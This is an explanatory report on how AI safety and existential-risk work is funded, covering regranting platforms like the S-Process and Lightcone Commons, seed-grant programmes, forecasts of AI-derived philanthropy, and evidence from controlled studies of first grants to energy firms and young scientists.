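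Manifund, the platform where Austin Chen works, began regranting in July 2023, planning to distribute about $2 million over six months. It posts proposals on a public website, where regrantors can explain their decisions and anyone can comment. This restores some of the public reasoning that the Long-Term Future Fund gave up as it grew.

### How the S-Process combines opinions

A regrantor with a fixed budget can overlook what other people are about to fund. The S-Process (short for "Simulation Process") addresses this by having several evaluators state how much they value each additional dollar to each project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has used it for years.

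Suppose an evaluator thinks the first $50,000 for a new group is worth 10 units per dollar, because it pays for a pilot, and any more is worth only 4. The evaluator also thinks money for an established laboratory is worth 6 units per dollar at any amount. The evaluator's money goes to the new group until the group has $50,000, and then to the laboratory. If a colleague has already given the group $50,000, all of this evaluator's money goes to the laboratory. An algorithm has the evaluators take turns allocating money by these values until it runs out. Evaluators can therefore give a newcomer a small grant even if they prefer to give most of their money to proven teams.

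The evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, discuss the applications and revise their estimates. Tallinn similarly estimates how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar, and he can adjust the final amounts.

His opinion of the recommenders can matter much more than their number. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve recommenders in three tracks. The three on the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million, though the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. The six on the Main Track directed $14.97 million, and the three on the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million. The fund distributed another $3.58 million according to an average of all twelve recommenders' views.

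The whole round came to $34.33 million. The list of recipients has 88 entries, averaging about $390,000 each, so most of the money went to organisations that had outgrown small grants.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, used the same method for Lightspeed Grants in 2023, with Tallinn again as the main funder. The application was meant to take one or two hours, and applicants in a hurry could ask for an answer within 14 days. Lightspeed Grants received about 600 requests totalling around $150 million. It recommended $9.62 million of the $21.29 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported for the second half of that year.

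### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives some individuals budgets for speculation grants, which they can make quickly and on their own, because newcomers may need money sooner than a group can decide. If the next round also backs the project, the fund refills the grantor's budget.

In 2025, just over half of the 82 speculation grants on the fund's list were for $40,000 or less. But the two largest were $520,000 for the Secure AI Project and $490,000 for a centre at RAND, a long-established research institute, so large organisations evidently found speed useful too.

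The rounds mostly agreed with the speculation grants already made. In 2025, the fund had already paid the projects concerned $6.74 million in speculation grants, of which $0.59 million (9%) exceeded what the round recommended. For 2024, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $4.84 million in speculation grants, of which $0.85 million (18%) exceeded the recommendations. The largest gap in 2025 was at the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had received $235,000 before the round recommended only $85,000.

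These percentages probably overstate how well the grantors chose. Seven organisations on the 2025 list account for the entire $0.59 million, and the round recommended something for all seven. The figure therefore seems to exclude speculation grants to projects that the round then rejected completely, which would be the grantors' worst picks.

Close agreement is also hard to interpret, because the grantors may be good at spotting promising work or may share the recommenders' tastes. Recommenders may also think better of a project because somebody they respect has already funded it.

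Speculation grants also became a way to screen applications. An application with one was guaranteed consideration in the round, and only six of the 88 entries on the 2025 list have none. In 2026, somebody familiar with the process pointed out to Oliver Habryka that recommenders can now add other applications themselves. Habryka replied that he still wouldn't feel comfortable telling applicants that a speculation grant was optional. The 2025 figures support him, though strong projects would get speculation grants more easily anyway. For applicants whom no grantor knows, a rule like this turns a fast extra source of money into another obstacle.

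Even with this filter, recommenders are short of time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been a recommender four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that more than 200 applications remained after filtering in the 2026 round. He was supposed to spend 30 hours on them, or about nine minutes each. He has always spent more, sometimes several times more, and still felt that the process was "clearly breaking down".

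### Lightcone Commons

Habryka opened the S-Process to other funders in the summer of 2026. His launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join. Funders can rank projects themselves, follow one or more evaluators, or bring their own. They see the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. Once they confirm their final amounts, they have two months to pay. If a funder doesn't pay, Lightcone bars them from all later rounds and promises to look for replacement funders.

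Applicants answer four questions: what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and some practical details. Individuals and companies can apply as well as charities, and a project no longer needs a speculation grant to compete on equal terms. Evaluators may stick to subjects they know. Mowshowitz, who is also an evaluator here, plans to ignore anything outside his main interests. Specialising should give applications in popular subjects a more careful reading than nine minutes allows, but every evaluator may leave an unusual project to somebody else.

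Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and his provisional list of funders came to about $24.3 million. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other funders put in another $10 million. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, offered about $5 million. The planned round depended heavily on these two, because without Moskovitz the remaining funders would have offered about $9.3 million, just short of the amount Tallinn required.

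Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants. The platform keeps 3%, and evaluators receive 2% of whatever they direct. The platform earns $1,050 on a $35,000 grant, close to the $1,000 that Habryka once estimated it costs to administer a grant. It earns only $300 on a $10,000 grant, so larger grants will probably have to subsidise small ones.

An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 for at least 60 to 80 hours of work in a first round. The fee is the same whether the money goes to two large organisations or to 30 individuals, although assessing 30 people takes far longer. Habryka thinks many of the most effective grants are small, but the fee gives evaluators no financial reason to look for them.

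### How two funders split a bill

When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to the total that each is giving away. Suppose funder A is giving away $10 million and wants the project to receive $100,000, while funder B is giving away $5 million and wants it to receive $150,000. Both want the project to receive at least $100,000, so they split that amount two to one, with A paying $66,667 and B paying $33,333. B then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, which brings its total to $83,333.

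If each had sent what it wanted the project to have, together they would have spent $250,000. The rule leaves A with $33,333 and B with $66,667 for the next projects on their lists. It also reduces the temptation to wait for someone else to pay. According to the Lightcone Commons website, investors like to be early because they get more of the company for their money, whereas donors would rather be last and save their money for causes that only they care about.

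Funder A could still cheat by leaving the project off its list. B would then pay the full $150,000, and A would save $66,667. B could save a little by bringing less money to the platform, since a budget of $2 million instead of $5 million would cut its share of the first $100,000 to $16,667. Mowshowitz says people can game the system somewhat, but only in ways others will notice. That may be too confident, because a funder who hides its interest in a project looks the same as one who has none. However, A does risk the project getting nothing if B changes its mind.

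The project ends up with the amount its keenest funder wants. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager's low score could get an application rejected even if two others loved it. On Lightcone Commons, the two who loved it would fund it, and the third would keep their money. This arrangement works much better for odd projects that might turn out to be very good, but it is worse at handling projects that might do harm.

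### What happens to a $10,000 direct grant

Lightcone Commons has its own version of speculation grants. A funder gives someone a budget for direct grants, which that person can make immediately. The next funding round repays the budget before a funded project gets anything more.

| Amount the next round gives the project | Repaid to the grantor's budget | New money for the project | Left unpaid in the grantor's budget |
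|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

The project keeps its $10,000 in every case. If the round declines the project, the grantor has $10,000 less to give to the next person. The grantor loses no personal savings, because the money came from a funder.

Over several rounds this makes a big difference. If a grantor starts with $50,000, spends the whole budget before every round, and gets back the share p that the rounds endorse, they can give away $50,000/(1 − p) in total. That is $500,000 if rounds endorse 90% of the money, $125,000 if they endorse 60%, and about $56,000 if they endorse 10%.

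A grantor who wants to keep giving therefore has a strong reason to choose projects that later evaluators will like. This would be a good incentive if the evaluators knew how the projects had turned out, but rounds are only three months apart, and a project usually has little to show by then. The evaluators mostly judge how promising the project looks, as the grantor did, but they know less about the person, so the system rewards grantors for predicting the evaluators' opinions. A grantor could follow Karnofsky's advice, back ideas that most experts doubt, and run out of money long before any of them succeeds.

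Habryka answers that funders can adjust the budgets. He encourages them to give more to grantors whose choices evaluators rate as highly effective, and to repay part of a grant that narrowly missed that rating. The platform has tools for both. This depends on funders taking an interest in individual $10,000 grants, which they hoped to delegate. A simpler remedy would be to guarantee a grantor's budget for two or three years and then look at what the projects achieved.

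Some grantors will bring their own money and expertise. Max Harms manages a small fund for research on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that let people correct them. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes $75,000 in prizes that he awarded on his own judgement for work already done. He passed over several of the field's best-known thinkers because he wanted to encourage lesser-known people. He also plans to make very small grants through Lightcone Commons. A specialist like him can probably judge a newcomer's first paper on corrigibility faster than a general evaluator can, though he warns that his awards reflect only one person's view.

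### Who gets noticed

Letting people fund those they know helps newcomers who already have connections. A student who has worked for a grantor can get money in a week, while an equally good student in a city without any AI safety researchers has to rely on the application form. Rebecca Kagan made the same complaint about the Long-Term Future Fund. Giving more individuals their own budgets only helps if those individuals know different people.

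Habryka chooses the evaluators, except for those whom funders bring. His first group included himself, Mowshowitz, Caleb Parikh of the Long-Term Future Fund, a senior figure at the research organisation Epoch AI, and MIRI's president and one of its co-founders. They disagree about many things, but most have moved in overlapping circles for years. Evaluators can also take part under pseudonyms.

The open application form lets strangers apply. Lightcone's screening team reads and rates every application as it arrives, and evaluators see those ratings before they start. One commenter asked whether the staff's criteria would influence which applicants get funded. The worry is sensible, because a busy evaluator may never open an application with one star.

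By default, funders, evaluators and direct grantors can all see a newcomer's application (Lightcone Commons, *Apply*). People who apply through the Epistemics Fund, which Ought sponsors, also enter the main round (Lightcone Commons, *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*). One form can thus reach funders an applicant has never heard of. But in future rounds evaluators will also see earlier comments that other evaluators chose to share, so a clumsy first application could hurt someone's chances with many funders for years. Letting applicants read and answer these comments could reduce this danger.

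Applicants in Russia and India will probably get nothing, because Habryka has found it almost impossible to send grants there. An Indian researcher suggested that Lightcone could pay for research as a service instead, since different rules apply to commercial contracts. Habryka thought this might be a lot easier and said he would look into it.

### When one funder disagrees with the rest

No one on Lightcone Commons can veto another funder's grant. Habryka wants people with very different views to be able to criticise each other's plans and still share the cost of whatever they agree on. Lightcone may refuse to handle a grant through its own charity or company, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly.

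A harmful project can get funded if just one funder mistakes it for a good one. If ten funders each independently have a 5% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them funds the project is 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Nick Bostrom and colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Vetoes create the opposite problem. If each of the ten could block any grant, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a good one, they would block 40% of good projects.

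Requiring a second supporter would be a compromise. With the same ten funders, a harmful project would find two supporters only about 9% of the time. But the requirement would also block many unusual ideas. A brilliant project that each funder has a 10% chance of appreciating would find at least one supporter 65% of the time, but at least two only 26% of the time. A second supporter therefore seems worth requiring for projects where a mistake could hurt other people, such as work on dangerous pathogens or a large public campaign, but not for a few months of study.

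These figures assume that funders judge independently, which they don't on a platform where they read each other's comments. Discussion may warn an enthusiast about a danger they had missed, but it may also lead ten people to make the same mistake. Mowshowitz thinks that established regranting organisations already make correlated mistakes and are too cautious, and he sees the platform as a way for new donors to avoid both problems.

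Scott Alexander's *Anima, Bicameral*, published in November 2026, describes two applicants from the first round as having almost opposite agendas. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist at Bicameral Labs, wants to build AI systems in ways that make them very unlikely to be conscious. He argues that nobody would then have to weigh their interests against those of humans. Anima Labs, whose founders use pseudonyms, studies AI systems as psychologically complex beings and objects to training them to show less emotion. Alexander reports that most reactions to Hoel's idea have been extremely negative, and that some people find it close to genocidal. He is unsure how Hoel's plans would work, but takes them seriously because he considers Hoel clever and hard-working.

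Vetoes would let Hoel's critics stop any funder on the platform from supporting him, and let admirers of his work do the same to Anima Labs. Without vetoes, two donors might pay for projects that partly cancel each other out, but that is probably less harmful at this early stage of research, since each group may learn something the other can use.

### Conflicts of interest

In a field this small, the people best able to judge an application often have a stake in the result. Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI, which was recommended for $1.607 million in that round. The Main Track recommended only $46,000 of this. The Freedom Track recommended the rest, and most of the total depended on MIRI raising matching donations elsewhere. These figures don't suggest that the two steered money to their own organisation, but they can't show whether other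 recommenders found it awkward to criticise MIRI while its leaders were taking part. Three of the twelve recommenders were anonymous, so outsiders can't check their connections.

Habryka's position is more complicated because he runs Lightcone Commons, recruits its evaluators and is one himself. His organisation collects the platform fee and also depends on donations. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that the organisation receive $1.311 million from Tallinn, who is now the platform's largest funder. Parikh evaluates projects on the platform, and two funds he leads planned to contribute about $2 million each to it.

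Mowshowitz has a different conflict of interest. In *Giving Tuesday* (2026), he includes a fundraising appeal from Balsa Research, a small policy group he founded, and promises his views on Lightcone Commons and the best places to donate. Balsa normally raises about $100,000 a year and was seeking $650,000. He is open about the connection, but some readers who might give to Balsa could also want his support for their own projects. He had worried that people would be less honest with him once he became an evaluator. That hadn't happened at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he said he would watch for it on the new platform.

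The main safeguard on Lightcone Commons is that funders decide whom to trust. Evaluators' rankings are visible by default to funders and other evaluators, so anyone who ranked a friend's project first would do so in front of colleagues who might know about the friendship. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't know the evaluators spend about ten hours reading their work and watching their debates. That may be enough to tell who argues well, but a newcomer to the field could easily miss who used to live together or work for the same employer. A short public list of each evaluator's jobs, investments and close relationships would help.

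Excluding everyone with a conflict can also leave good applications unfunded. When Alexander ran his own grants programme in 2025, he funded 42 of 654 applicants, and Astral Codex Ten lists complicated conflicts of interest among the reasons some good ideas got nothing. On a platform with several evaluators, another evaluator without the same ties could have judged those applications.

### The first round

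Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants by mid-November 2026. For newcomers, the round's total matters less than the share that went to individuals and new groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is a useful comparison because it used a similar method and had the same main funder. Three of its recommendations, totalling $690,000 or 2% of the money, were for researchers listed under their own names. Two of those researchers, John Wentworth and David Lorell, received their money through Lightcone Infrastructure.

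Speed will matter as well. Someone who applied the day after the first deadline, 23 August, faced a five-month wait for the second round's decisions. When a commenter objected to such delays, Habryka replied that the average wait should fall to about two months after the first round, and to two or three weeks if he can move to monthly rounds in early 2027. He also wants most successful applicants to receive some money from a direct grantor within a week or two of applying, though he limited direct grants in the first round. BlueDot already decides on its rapid grants in about five days.

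## First money for new organisations

A career grant has to cover one person's living costs for a few months, while a grant to a new organisation usually has to pay several people. If two founders each take a salary of $80,000 a year, and taxes, software and an office add a quarter to that, they spend about $16,700 a month. At that rate, $25,000 lasts six weeks and $150,000 lasts nine months.

Founders also need a legal entity that can employ people and accept donations. Registering a charity takes time, so some groups start under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and manages money for them. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for people who want to start AI safety organisations, founders can get a first grant before they have a legal entity, but they need an entity or a sponsor for grants of $2 million or more. As an organisation grows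 and more people depend on the founders' decisions, it also needs a board, independent of the founders, that can question the budget or replace the director.

An organisation has to close or find another funder when its grant runs out, while a person whose stipend ends can look for a job. Like people on short stipends, founders have to apply for more funding well before the money runs out, often with few results to show.

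Failure can also do more damage. A group that collapses in public leaves its staff without work and may put policymakers off the whole subject. A group that survives but works badly may be worse, because other people think the problem is already covered and don't start anything better. Coefficient Giving strongly recommends that founders first talk to anyone who might already be working on their idea, and some may find they should join an existing organisation instead. A funder has to consider all this before it makes a grant, which is partly why the Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers took much longer to assess a new organisation than a student seeking a stipend.

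### The Transformative AI Fund

After those managers left for other work, EA Funds started the Transformative AI Fund to concentrate on early-stage projects. It argues that too few organisations could spend the money it expects from AI fortunes. Fellowships and courses train many people, but there is much less help for those who want to start organisations that would employ them. Founders typically face months of uncertain fundraising when they could take a safe job instead. EA Funds thinks more people would try if they could count on early money, such as a first $25,000 for a pilot.

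EA Funds cites Coefficient Giving as a precedent for spending early. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expects more donors in future. The comparison is loose because GiveWell's recommendations include malaria nets, whose effects researchers have measured for years, while many of the new fund's grantees will not have any results yet.

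Grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The fund began with about $1 million, enough for 40 grants of $25,000 but fewer than seven of $150,000. It hopes to raise significantly more. It excludes most biosecurity and nuclear work because EA Funds sees fewer opportunities in those fields and has limited expertise in them. The exclusion may be part of why it sees fewer opportunities, since founders in those fields will take their ideas elsewhere.

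Lowe Lundin runs the fund full-time. He previously led AI grantmaking at another foundation and worked in venture capital. He was hiring one more person to assess grants. EA Funds promised quick and reliable answers but set no target, because it didn't want to publish numbers it couldn't yet stand behind. It plans to publish quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026, and has asked people to judge the fund by them.

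### Where the $37 billion comes from

The forecast behind this argument comes from Nan Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), where she calls it "napkin math". She adds up three pools of wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic and assumes that their owners will want to give away 10% a year. The last column of the table shows the result of lower rates for two of the pools.

| Pool | Assumption | Assets | Giving at 10% a year | Giving at lower rates |
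|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | It owns 26% of a company worth $850 billion | $220 billion | $22 billion | $11 billion (5%) |
| Anthropic's founders | They own 13% of a company worth $900 billion and give away 80% of it | $90 billion | $9 billion | $1.1 billion (1.2%) |
| Anthropic's employees | They have put shares aside for charity, with matching from the company | $60 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion (10%) |
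| Total | | $370 billion | $37 billion | $18 billion |

If both companies double in value and donors give 15% a year, the total comes to $111 billion, which Ransohoff rounds down to about $100 billion. She calls this intended giving, because donors may not find enough projects they like. She also warns that the companies could stumble, as FTX did, or go public later than expected.

Critics mostly dispute the 10% figure. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that even during earlier booms, wealthy people gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. *What if the third wave is a puddle* uses 1.2% and adds that share prices may fall before anyone sells. At 1.2%, the whole $370 billion would produce only $4.4 billion in donations a year.

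That estimate is too low, because the 1.2% describes people deciding whether to give away their own money. The OpenAI Foundation's stake already belongs to a charity, and the employees' accounts hold money set aside for giving. Ransohoff says foundations pay out an average of 5% to 9% a year. If the foundation gives 5% and only the founders behave like earlier billionaires, the total is still about $18 billion. Alex Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, also doubts the exact numbers, given the record of efforts like the Giving Pledge, but still expects a lot of new money.

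People repeat the forecast so often that it can seem better supported than it is. When Coefficient Giving's chief executive spoke of $40 billion a year, the news site TNW traced the number to Ransohoff and noted that Coefficient Giving was likely to benefit most.

The forecast also covers all causes. *The Absorption Problem* argues that most charities can't credibly claim to use much more money well and quickly. But the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) includes an argument that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, and a proposal to develop and distribute new vaccines for the world's poorest people. Both could be right, because global health has large programmes that can expand and existential-risk work has few. Donors who can't find enough AI safety organisations may fund vaccines instead. If 5% of the lower estimate went to existential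 risk, the field would receive $900 million a year from it. Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. So even that 5% could come close to matching the field's largest source of money.

### Three ways to get a first grant

BlueDot Impact makes seed grants for the first 6 to 12 months of a new project or organisation. It has made 19, worth $1.5 million and averaging about $79,000. They account for only 13% of the money in its four grant programmes, which fits EA Funds' complaint that funders do more to train people than to start organisations. BlueDot also runs a five-day Incubator Week in San Francisco, where people can find out whether they would make good co-founders. It pays their expenses and offers up to $200,000 in funding.

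Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for founders to take on critical AI safety problems that "no one owns". The funder compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and thinks AI needs similar institutions. It publishes a list of initiatives it would like to see but also accepts other ideas. It actively seeks founders by using talent scouts, paying for successful referrals and holding pitch days with other organisations.

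| | Transformative AI Fund | BlueDot's seed grants | Project Tailwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual size | $10,000 to $150,000 | $20,000 to $200,000 | $200,000 to $2 million at first, later $200 million or more |
| Time to a decision | No published target | About 4 weeks | Quick after a pitch meeting, but some applicants get no reply |
| Subjects | AI, including its overlap with biosecurity and nuclear risk | AI safety and biosecurity | Catastrophic risks from AI |
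| Source of ideas | Applicants | Applicants | The funder's list or applicants |

The Transformative AI Fund takes open applications, so it can find projects that nobody thought to ask for, and EA Funds expects these to include many of the fund's best grants. But the fund will tend to miss people who have never considered founding anything and problems that no applicant raises. It's also a poor match for a team that needs $1 million before it can start, such as a laboratory with expensive equipment.

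BlueDot is the only one of the three that supports biosecurity projects with no connection to AI. Applicants don't need to have taken one of its courses, though people who have are more likely to hear about the grants. The country restrictions on its career grants apply here too, and even its largest grant would run out quickly for founders who leave well-paid jobs.

Project Tailwind can match those salaries, but a student who needs $25,000 would have to ask for $200,000 or apply elsewhere. Coefficient Giving wants founders with a strong track record or relevant abilities, so it will probably overlook talented people who have had little chance to develop either. It automatically rejects applications that its software identifies as AI-generated, so an error by the software could exclude a good applicant. The value of its list also depends on whether its staff have identified the right problems.

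None of the three will fund a new organisation that works only on nuclear war.

### Small and large grants to energy firms

Nobody has run a controlled study of first grants to existential-risk organisations, but there is a good one on small companies. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) studies US Department of Energy grants to firms developing new energy technology. A firm first competes for about $150,000 to spend nine months testing whether its idea works. Winners can then apply for a further $1 million.

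Howell compared firms ranked just above and just below the cutoff for a grant, a method called regression discontinuity. Comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the effect, because the winners were probably better firms to begin with. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, which a separate office decided afterwards. If the office funded two grants, the second and third firms were probably very similar, but only one got the money.

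*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the study, describes data on 7,436 firms. On average, a competition had about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. The findings on the second grant's effects come from Howell's later summary, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*.

| Outcome | Effect of the first grant (about $150,000) | Effect of the second grant ($1 million) |
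|---|---|---|
| Firm later raises venture capital | Rises from 10% to 19% | None measurable |
| Firm earns revenue | Rises from 52% to 63% | None measurable |
| Patents | Three times more within three years | Small increase, weighted by citations |

At these rates, the department spent about $1.7 million on first grants for each additional firm that raised venture capital. The money for one second grant could fund six or seven first grants, which would on average lead 0.6 more firms to raise venture capital. Howell recommended moving money from second grants to first grants, and from older firms and regular winners to younger firms and new applicants. The first grant had its largest effects on the youngest firms, and firms with no previous patents accounted for much of the increase in patenting.

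She thinks the first grant worked because it paid for a test that investors wanted to see. Oscilla Power, which planned to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011 and spent it on modelling and testing a prototype. That November it raised $1.6 million from investors, and its chief executive said the tests had helped.

The grant seems unlikely to have worked as a stamp of approval. The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so winning should have told investors little about a firm's quality. Nearly all of the 30 venture capitalists Howell interviewed also dismissed this explanation. Santoleri et al. are more cautious, because the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of approval, and there is no direct causal evidence on approval alone. MATS also had difficulty predicting success, finding that applications gave only a rough idea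 of who would do well.

The second grant's weak results partly reflect who applied for it. Almost 40% of first-round winners didn't apply, and these were disproportionately firms that had already raised venture capital. The rules also excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors. The results therefore don't show that a strong team has no use for $1 million, since many of the strongest had left the programme to raise larger sums elsewhere.

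### Charities without investors or customers

Much of the first grant's value came from the investment that followed. A working prototype persuaded an investor, who stood to lose money by being wrong, to pay for the rest. A charity that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe can run a pilot to show that it hired good people or published a useful report, but not that a catastrophe is now less likely. It also has no sales to suggest that anyone values its work, so the next funder still has to rely largely on its own judgement.

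Existential-risk work also has far fewer funders than startups have venture capitalists, and these funders tend to know each other. If Coefficient Giving dislikes an idea, a small grant from BlueDot may support the founders for a year without leading to further funding. The two funders have close ties, so they may well agree about which groups to support anyway.

Howell's firms were also more established than many applicants to the Transformative AI Fund. The median firm was six years old, and applying could take one or two employees two months. The study is therefore better evidence about $150,000 grants to existing teams than about whether $25,000 can bring a team together.

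The grants had larger effects in years when venture capital was scarce. This suggests that a first grant may matter less in AI safety in 2026, when money is plentiful, than in fields with fewer donors. But Howell also found larger effects in cities where investors spent more relative to the local economy. A first grant seems to help most when founders can't easily get early money but have a good chance of raising more once they have something to show. AI safety is close to this situation if EA Funds is right that large funders ignore groups at the $25,000 stage and look at them later.

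### Should the funder choose the problem?

Howell and her colleagues also studied a reform relevant to choosing between open applications and a funder's list of topics. The US Air Force ran competitions on very specific topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it added an open competition in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning the open competition made a firm more likely to raise venture capital and to have the military adopt its technology, and it led to more patents and more original ones. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these.

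The open competition attracted more start-up-like firms, which were less likely to have worked for the military before. Openness also made a difference among firms that applied to both kinds of competition, so the difference in applicants doesn't fully explain its effect. Conventional topics worked better when they were less specific.

This is encouraging for the Transformative AI Fund, but it's only weak evidence against Project Tailwind, which accepts other ideas and has stated aims much broader than a new kind of paint. It suggests that Coefficient Giving should describe the problem and leave the solution to founders. But the Air Force had staff who could use a new product and see whether it worked. A funder that wants somebody to investigate AI accidents may have to specify the role more closely, because no customer will tell the founders what is missing.

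### Are founders scarcer than first cheques?

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising AI safety projects than people to work on them, and that a lack of talent is the main limit on what it can achieve. If so, a new fund for small grants might only give more choice to founders who could already raise money. EA Funds agrees that good founders are hard to find, but says their number depends partly on how risky it is to start an organisation.

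According to Howell's summary, when federal research money fell, university researchers became almost half as likely to found a high-tech company, apparently in part because they turned to private funders, who often claimed the results for themselves. Money with few conditions therefore seems to help people start new ventures. But Howell also reports that tax credits for early investors increased the number of investments by about 18% without producing more high-tech firms or jobs. Much of the extra money went to slow-growing companies, including some whose founders' relatives or colleagues would have invested anyway. Early money is more likely to create new organisations if it reaches people who would not otherwise start one, but funders can't easily tell who they are.

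By a rough calculation, existential-risk work might need more than 1,400 founders to use another $900 million a year. If a successful organisation can spend $5 million a year, the field would need 180 more of them. If one in four groups that receive a first grant of $75,000 grows to that size, funders would have to support 720 groups. Those grants would total $54 million, only 6% of one year's extra money, but with two founders per group, they would require 1,440 people. MATS fellows have helped start roughly one organisation or team for every 17 fellows. At that rate, 180 organisations would require about 3,000 fellows, even if every organisation succeeded.

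A few very large organisations could absorb the same money. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and six grants of that size would total more than $900 million. It also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after first speaking with him, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Neither case fits EA Funds' claim that large grants depend on earlier small ones. However, Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, and few people can start with that kind of reputation.

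Enough money can also ease the shortage of founders. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and it tells founders to budget for competitive salaries. An engineer with a large salary is unlikely to resign for $25,000. The same sum may be decisive for a recent graduate or an academic with a free summer, who might later need a much larger grant. Small first grants and Project Tailwind are therefore useful to different people, and the small grants depend more on someone being ready to make a second one.

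Managers may be harder to find than founders. A new organisation needs someone who can hire, run a budget and deal with staff who disagree, and it often has to recruit that person from an established group that also needs them. If a good manager leaves a proven team to run a pilot that fails, the field also loses the work they would have done in their old job. Hiring an experienced manager from another industry would avoid that loss, though they would need time to learn the subject.

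Coefficient Giving says its impact is limited mainly by staff time. It has simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A full-time team at EA Funds could help by finding and testing groups that are too small for Coefficient Giving to consider. But if large funders don't have time to look at the groups that do well, more first grants will only increase the number of groups waiting for larger ones.

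### How many of them last?

Funders announce how many organisations they helped start much more often than how many survived. Coefficient Giving credits Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that works mostly outside existential risk, with helping to launch more than 50 charities. When Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven AI safety organisations from its winter 2024–25 programme, it said that "a number" had already received initial funding. Neither statement includes a survival rate, though Catalyze's organisations had only just finished the programme.

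Halcyon Futures supports founders in AI safety and related fields. According to Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, Halcyon has helped start 20 organisations that together raised over $350 million within 24 months. That averages about $17.5 million each, but a single organisation could have raised most of the total. The figures are also second-hand, and Halcyon may choose founders whom investors would have backed anyway.

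Even a reliable survival rate would be hard to interpret. A weak charity can survive for years on one loyal donor, and a good founder may close a project as soon as a pilot shows that it won't work. Howell reported no robust effect on survival in 2014, but her later summary includes it among the outcomes that the first grant improved. Follow-on money from a funder with no ties to the first would be better evidence than survival, especially if the new funder had seen some of the group's work.

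In two years, BlueDot could report how many of the groups that received its 19 seed grants are still operating. If ten were, though, the long-run survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. EA Funds says that many organisations got their first funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. Somebody could use the fund's public grants database to identify those organisations, then check which still exist, how many people they employ and who funds them now.

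## What controlled studies of early-career science grants show

Funders of existential-risk work know something about what their grantees did next, but almost nothing about the people they turned down. Public funders of science keep records of both groups, which researchers have used to follow thousands of young scientists, in one case for up to 16 years after the funding decision.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

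Several of these studies compare applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff, as Howell did with energy firms. Suppose a funder scores applications out of 100 and funds those that reach 70. If applicants who scored 70 go on to have much better careers than those who scored 69, but there is no similar jump between 68 and 69 or between 70 and 71, the grant is the most likely reason.

The comparison fails if somebody can move a favoured application over the line, because the people just above it will then differ from those just below. It also has to account for funders that make exceptions. If crossing the line raises the chance of a grant from 20% to 80%, and the average number of later papers rises by 0.6, then the grant itself adds one paper (0.6 papers divided by the 0.6 rise in the chance of a grant). *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of fellowships from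 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), warns that the method doesn't fit many science funders, because their staff can depart from the reviewers' recommendations.

Rejected applicants in these studies could look for money elsewhere, and many found it, so the method measures something close to counterfactual impact, but only for applicants near the funding threshold. An applicant who scored far above it may have had other offers, so the grant may have added little, while one who scored far below it might not have been able to use the money at all. The results can therefore help a funder decide whether to lower its threshold slightly, but they can't show the effect on everyone it would fund, which it needs to know when deciding whether to run the programme at all.

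### One more paper in five years

Postdoctoral fellowships are the grants in these studies most like career grants in existential-risk work, because they mainly buy one junior person's time. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all applications for NIH postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000. A fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. Comparing applicants near the funding cutoff gave the same result as a conventional statistical comparison of winners and losers.

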